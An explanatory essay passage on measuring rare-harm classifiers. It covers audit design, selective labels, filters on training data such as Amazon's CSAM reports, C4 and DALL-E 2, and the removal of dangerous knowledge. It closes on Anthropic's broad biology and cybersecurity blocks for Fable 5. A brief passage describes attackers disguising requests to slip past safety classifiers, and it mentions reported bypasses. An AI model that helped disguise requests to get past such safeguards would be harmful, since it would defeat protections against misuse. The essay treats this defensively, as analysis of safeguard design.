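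Begg and Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. It requires a definitive test for at least some patients with negative results. Let $N_+$ and $N_-$ be the numbers of patients with positive and negative screening results, and let $d_+$ and $d_-$ be the shares of *checked* patients in each group who have the disease. Then

$$\text{corrected sensitivity}=\frac{N_+\,d_+}{N_+\,d_++N_-\,d_-}.$$

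*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with positive scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with negative scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the same cancer rates hold for the patients without biopsies, there are about 67 cancers among all the positive scans and 50 among all the negative ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

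The correction is unstable when checks find few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the definitive test. In five runs on the same data, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, although the true value was 0.75. They cite a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

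The problem is far worse in the running example. If the company audits 10,000 unflagged conversations, it has about a 99% chance of finding no misses, in which case the correction gives a sensitivity of 100%. If it finds the one missed conversation, the correction implies about 100 misses a day and a sensitivity of 8%. An audit of that size can't produce an estimate near the true sensitivity of 90%.

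### How large a random audit has to be

About one in a million unflagged conversations is dangerous. By the rule of three, the company would need to read about three million of them, drawn from several days of traffic, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a year.

If those three million contained nothing dangerous, the company could be fairly confident that it misses no more than about one dangerous conversation a day. A clean audit of only 300,000 would be consistent with up to ten misses a day, and so with a sensitivity as low as 47%. Even a tiny rate of missed cases therefore has to be compared with the base rate. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the same warning for higher base rates. If 1% of cases are relevant and an audit shows that missed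 ones make up at most 0.5% of all cases, the guaranteed sensitivity is just 50%.

As with checking very low scores, reviewers' mistakes could far outnumber the real cases. If reviewers wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, they would add about 3,000 false positives to the three real cases.

Random audits are still worth doing on a smaller scale, because they don't depend on guessing where the misses are. If a new trick let through attacks in one in 10,000 conversations, a random audit of 30,000 conversations would probably find at least one.

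### Denser sampling near the threshold

The company can find more misses by reading more of the conversations that almost reached the threshold. This is a form of importance sampling, which *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) describes as a remedy for the huge random samples that rare events require. To keep the estimate unbiased, the company gives each find a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that the audit would select dangerous conversation $i$, the estimated number of misses is

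$$\hat M=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{finds}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

In the running example, the natural place to look is among the conversations that setting B would flag but setting A does not.

| Unflagged conversations | Number per day | Dangerous per day | Share audited | Expected finds in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that B would flag | about 19,000 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 9 |
| All others | about 980,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

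Each of the nine misses found counts as ten, so the estimate is 90 misses in 100 days, close to the true 100. A purely random audit of the same number of conversations would find only 0.3 on average. Reading about 2,900 conversations a day still takes 12 people, nearly three times as many as reviewing setting A's flags.

This audit works because the example assumes that most misses score just below the threshold, but a new kind of attack may score very low. If attackers discovered a trick that added ten dangerous conversations a day to the second row of the table, the classifier's sensitivity would fall to about 45%, and the audit would still have a 37% chance of finding none of them in 100 days. Even without such a trick, the audit might happen to find one dangerous conversation in that row, which would count as 1,000 and make the sensitivity look like 45%.

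Weighting also requires every case to have some chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely realistic when people decide which outcomes become known, because some cases look so clear that everyone handles them the same way. A company that designs its own audit can meet the requirement by sampling at least a few conversations at every score.

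### When reviewers know more than the classifier

Weights based on the classifier's score can fail if something else influenced which cases people checked. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test, cardiac catheterisation. They choose patients for it partly using symptoms and blood tests that are not among the models' inputs.

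An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead a model. Suppose 1% of patients have a kind of heart disease that doesn't appear on the ECG. Doctors test everyone with an alarming ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 90% of those with the hidden disease, because of their symptoms, but only 5% of the others. The hidden disease then affects 15% of tested patients with a normal ECG and 1% of those with an alarming one. Even if another 10% of the patients with alarming ECGs have a detectable disease, a model trained on tested patients will learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk of heart disease.

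Something like this seems to have happened with real patients. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict which of them would need a stent or bypass surgery. The models did this with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. When the same models were used to predict a major cardiac event or death within 30 days among untested patients, their AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than chance. Models trained on types of heart attack that are easier to see on an ECG had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 in the untested group.

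The comparison is imperfect because the untested patients' outcomes were only a stand-in for missed disease. Some of these patients were also very ill, so doctors may have left them untested because they were too frail for the procedure. But a simulation with known answers produced the same reversal. Weighting by the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal, but it disappeared when the weights used the true chances of testing, including the information hidden from the model.

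An AI company could have the same problem if its investigators review some conversations because of payment records or outside tips. A classifier trained only on the text may learn to treat innocuous requests in those conversations as signs of danger. The company should record why it reviewed each conversation and keep those prompted by outside evidence separate from ordinary flags.

When the reasons are unknown, researchers can sometimes use differences between decision-makers, as the Pennsylvania study did with strict and lenient physicians. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* gives conditions under which these differences are enough to calculate a classifier's true error rate, and a range of possible rates when they aren't. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range for some measures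 of performance when decision-makers saw information that the algorithm lacks. A classifier with one fixed threshold has no such variation, but the company could create some by lowering the threshold for a small random share of traffic.

### Outcomes that a response hides or changes

Even if reviewers read every conversation, they would not know which ones would have led to harm. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court can find out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, so the missing outcomes are those of people the judge considered risky. An unaudited classifier lacks labels for the cases it classified as safe, and if it also blocks the requests it flags, the outcomes of those requests are missing too.

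A reviewer can judge whether a blocked request broke the rules, but not whether the user would have carried out an attack. The reviewer would give the same verdicts whether every blocked request would have led to an attack or only one in 50. But the cost ratio would differ 50-fold between those two cases, because it depends on how much harm each correct block prevents.

In medicine, acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. The patients die, which appears to confirm the predictions, and nobody learns whether any were wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. Those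 patients do worse because they don't get the treatment, and the hospital may not notice if improved technology makes the treatment worthwhile for them.

Successful treatment has the opposite effect, turning true positives into apparent false ones. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 5% risk, and treatment prevents half of the events. Only 2.5% of the group then have the event, so the model appears to overestimate their risk. If the hospital retrains it on these records, it will predict 2.5%. With a treatment threshold of 3%, the hospital would stop treating the group and the risk would return to 5%. (Suicide prediction is open to the same distortion, though any effect of REACH VET on deaths has been too small to detect.)

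### Accurate predictions that do harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can remain accurate while its use harms patients. In their example, a hospital wants to spare some people with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the predictions are good. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the people it was helping. They now die even sooner, which widens the gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

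van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Patients treated under the model | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Low-risk | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
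| High-risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A warning system for rare disasters usually resembles the last row, since it gives high-risk cases protection that nobody had before. If the protection works, those cases suffer less harm, and the model becomes worse at predicting who will be harmed. An organisation that watches only the AUC might then withdraw a useful system.

Calibration can mislead in the same way. Under similar assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes didn't affect outcomes. Real policies are messier, since doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, but the result undercuts the common practice of monitoring a model by checking that its predictions stay accurate.

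They recommend measuring outcomes directly, ideally in a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model. No feasible trial would be large enough to measure the effect on a catastrophe that may never have happened. But a company can still use a trial to measure more common outcomes, such as whether blocked users give up or rephrase their requests and try again.

### Active learning for rare harms

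To train a better classifier, rather than measure the current one, the company can choose the most informative cases to label, a method called active learning. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it for an early moderation classifier. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

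Prompts were chosen for labeling in three ways. Some were picked at random, to keep the data representative. Others were picked from those the current model scored above a threshold, and the rest from those with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

The test started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran for three rounds of training. In each round the model scored 500,000 real prompts, and about 2,000 were selected for labelling. About 40% of the prompts chosen by active learning had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The gain ranged from 10-fold to 22-fold across categories. For hateful threats, the share was 0.67% with active learning and 0.03% with random selection, or about 13 examples per round compared with less than one. Classifiers trained on the prompts chosen by active learning also improved more in every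 category than those trained on random ones.

At the running example's base rate, the same method would find very few dangerous conversations. The 500,000 conversations scored in each round would contain about five, and even with a 22-fold gain, a batch of 2,000 would contain less than one on average. Markov and colleagues faced a milder shortage and supplemented their data with synthetic examples. The method would also need to choose uncertain cases differently, because at a cost ratio of 10,000 the difficult decisions are at scores around 0.0001, not 0.5.

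Active learning can preserve a model's blind spots because the current model helps choose the next training examples. Markov and colleagues found random audits of their labels inefficient, so for each category they checked ten examples that labellers had marked harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%. The second group helped them estimate how many harmful cases the labellers had missed, but it could not include cases that the model had also missed.

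A second classifier with different weaknesses can check the cases that the first one passes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adds such a check to existing safety classifiers. Some of those classifiers had trouble with responses that agree to help with a harmful request but contain nothing harmful. In the paper's tests, the check caught up to 81% of the unsafe items that a classifier had passed. In the running example, that would add at most 0.8 catches a day. If the second check had a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also add about 1,000 false alarms.

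### When over-flagging helps

A lower threshold lets reviewers label more cases, a benefit that the expected-cost rule leaves out. Under setting B, they would see about 27 more dangerous conversations a month than under setting A, all of a kind that A misses.

Theorists call this situation apple tasting, after an inspector who can tell whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) analyses a version in which the learner sees the correct label only after predicting 1, which here means flagging the case. If the learner stops flagging a certain kind of case, it therefore gets no new labels for that kind.

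Learning is still possible with one-sided (apple-tasting) feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that, in the standard setting where one rule in a class is always right, any class that can be learned with full feedback can also be learned with apple-tasting feedback. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that choose which case to judge next, which is closer to the position of a company planning an audit. But "learnable" in this theory means that the share of mistakes eventually shrinks towards zero. The theory counts a miss and a false alarm as equal mistakes, so this guarantee is little reassurance if one early miss could be a catastrophe.

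The extra labels also have to be right. Suppose reviewers recognise every dangerous conversation but wrongly confirm 2% of false alarms.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "dangerous" labels per day | 9 | 9.9 |
| Wrong "dangerous" labels per day | 20 | 400 |
| Share of "dangerous" labels that are wrong | 69% | 98% |

Under B, the next version would learn mainly to flag harmless cases that reviewers mistake for dangerous ones, and reviewers would then see more of them. Cautious labelling instructions or a drift in reviewers' criterion could have the same effect. If the company skipped review and labelled every flag dangerous, A alone would add 1,000 wrong labels a day.

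The obvious remedy is to have a second person read the confirmed flags, which under A means only 29 conversations a day. If the two readers' errors were independent, fewer than one wrong label a day would remain, but both readers will often misjudge the same misleading conversations.

The company can also get some of B's labels without adopting B or blocking users just to collect them. The audit described earlier, which covers one in ten of the conversations between the two thresholds, would find about 2.7 of the 27 extra dangerous conversations a month.

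### Runaway feedback

Where reviewers look can depend on what they found before, and small differences can then grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this using an urn of coloured balls. In the model, police draw a ball each day, whose colour decides which of two areas they patrol. If they discover a crime there, they put the ball back with another of the same colour, which makes them more likely to patrol that area again. Otherwise they put back only the ball they drew.

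If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the balls at the start and on luck. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the police eventually send all their patrols to the area with the higher rate.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the one of two areas with more crime. When the data included only crimes discovered by patrols, the simulated police ended up sending every patrol to that area. Adding crimes reported by residents makes the error much smaller, because those reports don't depend on where the police go. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the urn formula gives the area a long-run share of about 60% of patrols.

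Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding a larger share of the crimes discovered in the area that police visit more. If police go to one area 90% of the time, 90% of the crimes they discover there are left out of the training data, along with 10% of those they discover in the other area. On average, this has the same effect as weighting each crime by one divided by the chance of a visit to its area. In the simulations, patrols then settled near the correct split.

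An AI company would create a similar loop if it divided reviewers between cyberattacks and biological weapons according to how many cases of each they had confirmed. The risk is smaller with a single classifier and a fixed threshold, because it flags any case that scores high enough, however many similar cases reviewers have found. Reports from victims or other companies could help, as residents' reports do, but they may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

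The correction assumes that police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may not work otherwise. If reviewers recognised 90% of cyberattack requests but only 30% of biological weapons requests, the ratio of biological weapons requests to cyberattack requests would appear to be a third of its true value, even after weighting by how often reviewers looked. The company would need to plant known examples of both kinds to discover that reviewers recognised one less often than the other.

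## Over-inclusive filters on the data that train generative models

Companies that build generative models, which produce text or images, often filter the training data and delete whatever is flagged. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information before training. Developers can set a very low threshold for flagging because deleting a harmless web page doesn't cut off a user's access or send a patient to hospital.

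The harm from wrongly removing training data appears later, in what the model fails to learn. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 5% of the data. If the errors were random, every subject would lose 5% of its text, and the developer could replace it with more of the same. But a filter's false positives tend to resemble its target. If half of them come from a subject that makes up 3% of the data, that subject loses five sixths of its text.

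### Amazon's million false reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before training its models on them. It removed 1,098,047 items and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that human reviewers had later confirmed only 4,376 of them. The PPV was therefore 0.4%, or about 250 flags for each confirmed item.

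The false positive rate was still very low. Amazon has not said exactly how many items it scanned, but the rate would be very low for any number in the billions.

| Items scanned | False positive rate | Confirmed items per million scanned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.11% | 4.4 |
| 2 billion | 0.05% | 2.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.4 |

Amazon told reporters, "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning," according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. A spokesperson said Amazon believed it had over-reported to avoid missing something.

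According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the tool used hashes, short codes computed from files, to compare items with a database of known abuse material. Exact hashes match only identical files and would produce almost no false positives. Amazon probably used perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look alike, so a cropped or resized copy still matches. The threshold is how much two hashes can differ and still match.

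This threshold is easy to defend for deleting training data, because almost anyone would delete 250 ordinary images to keep one image of child abuse out of a model. The false positives also made up at most about 0.1% of the data, and Amazon could replace them.

But Amazon used the same threshold for reporting, where the harms and benefits are quite different. The reports included neither the file nor its hash, and NCMEC told Amazon that it could do nothing with them. Since such reports could not prevent harm, weighing harms against benefits would not have justified them at any threshold, though companies also have a legal duty to report such material. Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the necessary information, and that it used a separate channel to keep them from diluting its other reports.

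Amazon already had a more careful process for its photo storage service, which also uses hash matching but has people verify the matches. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025. According to Amazon's figures, the training data accounted for 98% of the suspected material that the company and its subsidiaries reported that year, but only 17% of the material they confirmed.

### What the false reports did to NCMEC's figures

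Amazon and its subsidiaries made only 64,195 reports in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). In 2025, Amazon's reports on training data made up 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Other companies made more than 12,000 reports about training data.

NCMEC announced 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 for all of 2024. About 380,000 of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and none of those concerned AI-generated material. For months, the public misread the increase, and news stories and the press release for a Senate bill treated it as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, and the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out in a letter to NCMEC, published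 by Stanford CIS, that it could mean either old images in training data or new images made by a model.

Even the correction overstated the filter's accuracy. When the origin of the reports became public in January 2026, Pfefferkorn and Techdirt described them as matches to known abuse material, although Techdirt noted that many might be false. NCMEC had only just learned about the false positives and could not have found them itself without the files.

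Amazon eventually retracted 1,093,671 reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed items. It also added filtering steps that it says substantially reduce the false positive rate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* says that people at Amazon now confirm matches from the public web before the company reports them, and that the reports include the files, file names and sources. Checking all 1.1 million flags at ten seconds each would take one person about a year and a half, a small expense for a company of Amazon's size.

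Reviewing every flag measured the filter's PPV, but its sensitivity remains unknown. Hash matching can't recognise new abuse images and may miss heavily altered copies of known ones. Suppose Amazon scanned two billion items and missed as many abuse images as it found. A random audit of 1.1 million unflagged items, as many as the flagged items reviewed, would then find only two or three of the missed images.

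Amazon could check how many of the 4,376 confirmed items a stricter threshold would also have caught. If it would have caught nearly all of them, the over-inclusive threshold mostly added false reports.

### How DALL-E 2's filters removed women

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures collected to train DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI set the classifiers' thresholds to favour sensitivity over positive predictive value, reasoning that it could always teach a model more later but would struggle to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed was harmless.

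OpenAI also looked for harmful images that its classifiers missed. Its labellers first checked images flagged at a very low threshold, which helped reduce false positives but not misses. OpenAI then identified labelled images that versions of the classifier had wrongly passed, searched the unlabelled data for similar ones, and had people label those. This method can find more examples of a known weakness, but not a kind of harmful image that nobody has labelled yet.

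To test the filters, OpenAI trained one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered one produced almost only images of men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

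The repair was to give more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. If a filter removes 75% of dog pictures and 50% of cat pictures, counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and gave image $x$ the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

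An image to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4. This correction is much the same as weighting audited cases by one divided by their chance of selection. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would recognise broad categories instead of learning the filters' exact rules.

With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" both came within about 1% of their original values. But reweighting can only use images that passed the filter. If a filter deletes every photograph of women at the beach, giving more weight to photographs of women in offices will restore the frequency of women, but the model will still have no examples of women at the beach to learn from.

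OpenAI later loosened its data filters for DALL·E 3 and relied more on safeguards in the finished system, including refusals by ChatGPT. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the looser filters enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

### The blocklist behind C4

A list of forbidden words can skew data more than a classifier can. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a collection of web pages that Google used to train its T5 language model. C4's creators had discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

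The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The losses also differed by dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some web pages.

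After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's pages were in African American English. Judging by the removal rates, the share would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist, so most of the shortage came from the original collection of pages or C4's other filters. Dropping the blocklist, as Dodge and colleagues recommend for future collections, would fix only part of the shortage.

More recent work finds similar patterns in other filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared strategies for removing harmful text and found that they always removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters, including C4's blocklist. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people.

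Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences for the same study and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers chose many of the sentences for being ones on which the automated systems disagreed. Despite flagging so much harmless text, the filters also missed a good deal. One AI safety classifier marked as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters.

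### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers of language models have begun to filter out text that could help someone build a weapon, mainly because, as OpenAI said about its image models, it is hard to make a model forget what it has learned. Developers can train a finished model to forget dangerous facts, but a few hundred steps of further training can usually bring them back. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

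O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters in two stages, a main stage on web text and a final stage with more scientific papers and instructions. They removed documents related to biological threats and "erred on the side of over-filtering". Their stricter filter deleted any document with at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the final one.

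In tests, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. But the published figures imply that it also flagged about half of the harmless documents, which were mostly general biology papers. Biology therefore lost a much larger share of its text than the web as a whole did.

A milder version gave the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Its threshold was still very low, at 0.0105. If its scores were calibrated, that would mean treating a missed document as about 94 times as bad as a wrongly deleted one.

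The table shows average scores on two versions of a test of knowledge related to biological threats, where guessing gives 25%, and on four general benchmarks.

| Filter | Removed from final stage | Threat-related knowledge | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist in both stages | 9.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in final stage | 5.0% | 30.4% | 57.9% |

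Both filters removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Deleting nearly twice as many documents from the final stage lowered the score by half a point, well within the margin of error for a test of about 1,000 questions. Using the classifier in both stages gave a similar score of 30.5%. The extra caution therefore had no measurable benefit in this experiment.

The apparent improvement in general ability is also doubtful, because nearly all of it came from one reading test. None of the four benchmarks focuses on the subjects that lost the most text. A sample of documents removed by the milder filter included a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code. A model could lose much of the web's information about the pandemic's economic and social effects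 without scoring lower on any standard test.

The benefit of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of threat-related text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could resist. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

### A less aggressive filter at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, put more weight on keeping useful knowledge. Working at Anthropic, they filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried a range of thresholds. The threshold they highlighted reduced accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics or science. More aggressive filtering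 mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology.

The two studies used different models and tests, so the larger reduction in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't prove that a lower threshold works better. Chen and colleagues also don't say what share of the data they removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documentation for released models often omits this figure, which makes filters hard to compare.

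The classifier that performs best in testing may not be the best filter for real training data. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by AI models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions performed best. It was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it as a second check after a smaller classifier. The combination slightly increased dangerous knowledge, while the smaller classifier alone reduced it. The researchers suspect that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones in the test.

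### Filtering words instead of documents

Much of the harmless text that a filter removes comes from documents that contain only a little of the material it targets. But keeping those documents whole is risky, because models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases quoted on English web pages.

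Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces them. They tested this filtering by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing knowledge of weapons.

Models trained with token filtering retained more biology knowledge than models trained with document filtering when both had lost the same amount of medical knowledge. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model was no better at medicine than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

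Rathi and Radford also found some support for over-inclusive thresholds. A poor classifier could still remove the target knowledge if they lowered its threshold, provided the generative model had enough training. Lowering the threshold also removed more of the other text, so it can make up for a weak classifier only where the developer can do without the neighbouring subjects.

Some subjects are hard to filter out without losing useful knowledge. *Open Technical Problems* asks whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Developers of biological models have accepted losing a broad range of data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes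 animals, plants and fungi. This rule needs no classifier, but it excludes harmless viruses along with dangerous ones.

Two newer methods change the consequences of a false positive. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a marker before hazardous sentences instead of deleting them, so the model can still learn from a sentence marked by mistake. But the model also learns the dangerous knowledge, so safety depends on the model refusing to share it.

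*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a method that actively suppresses unwanted knowledge during training. In a test, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to acquire medical knowledge as one whose training data had only been filtered. If a developer used an over-inclusive filter to choose the text to suppress, the model might unlearn harmless material that it could otherwise have learned elsewhere. Each false positive would then do more harm, so the filter would need a higher threshold.

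## How cautious safeguards change what AI models do

Developers can't remove all dangerous knowledge from a model's training data, so they also have to control what the model does with it. They can run a separate classifier that reads the conversation and blocks a request or sends it to a weaker model. They can also use training examples and rewards to teach the model itself to refuse.

A separate classifier and refusals trained into the model both produce false positives, which may look alike to the user, but the classifier's are much easier to undo. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that blocked requests in much of cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organisations, had some of those blocks lifted. Anthropic did not have to train a second model to offer both. If it had trained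 the refusals into the model, Mythos 5 would have had them too.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the company's policy for its cybersecurity classifiers. They should block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. They should also block requests that fall within a safety margin beyond these, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

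Besides reducing ordinary misses, a margin helps against people who disguise their requests, which the expected-cost rule does not consider. Suppose that the cost ratio is $r$, so the classifier should block anything with odds of harm above $1/r$. If an attacker can disguise a request so that its apparent odds fall by a factor of $k$, the classifier will still catch it only if the threshold is lowered to odds of

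$$\frac{1}{k\,r}.$$

If missing a harmful request is 100 times as bad as blocking an honest one, and attackers can make the odds of harm look ten times lower than they are, the classifier has to block requests that appear to have odds of only 1 to 1,000 of being harmful. Honest users whose requests score in that range lose access because of what attackers might do.

The margin also limits what a partly successful attacker gains, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may only reach requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic categorized all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor bypasses of this kind.

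### Why Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened.

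Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the evidence behind this decision. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on such a weapon.

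Dangerous biology is hard to separate from useful biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. A malicious expert can make a request look like vaccine or drug research.

Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives, so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, by Anthropic's estimate.

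How much harm a false positive does depends on the alternative. Anthropic defended the launch by comparing it with a delay. By that comparison, blocking biology did biologists little harm, since they would not have had Fable 5 anyway and could still use Opus 4.8. Many of the complaints relied on a comparison with a precise classifier, which would have let biologists use the best public model for their work.

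### What users experienced

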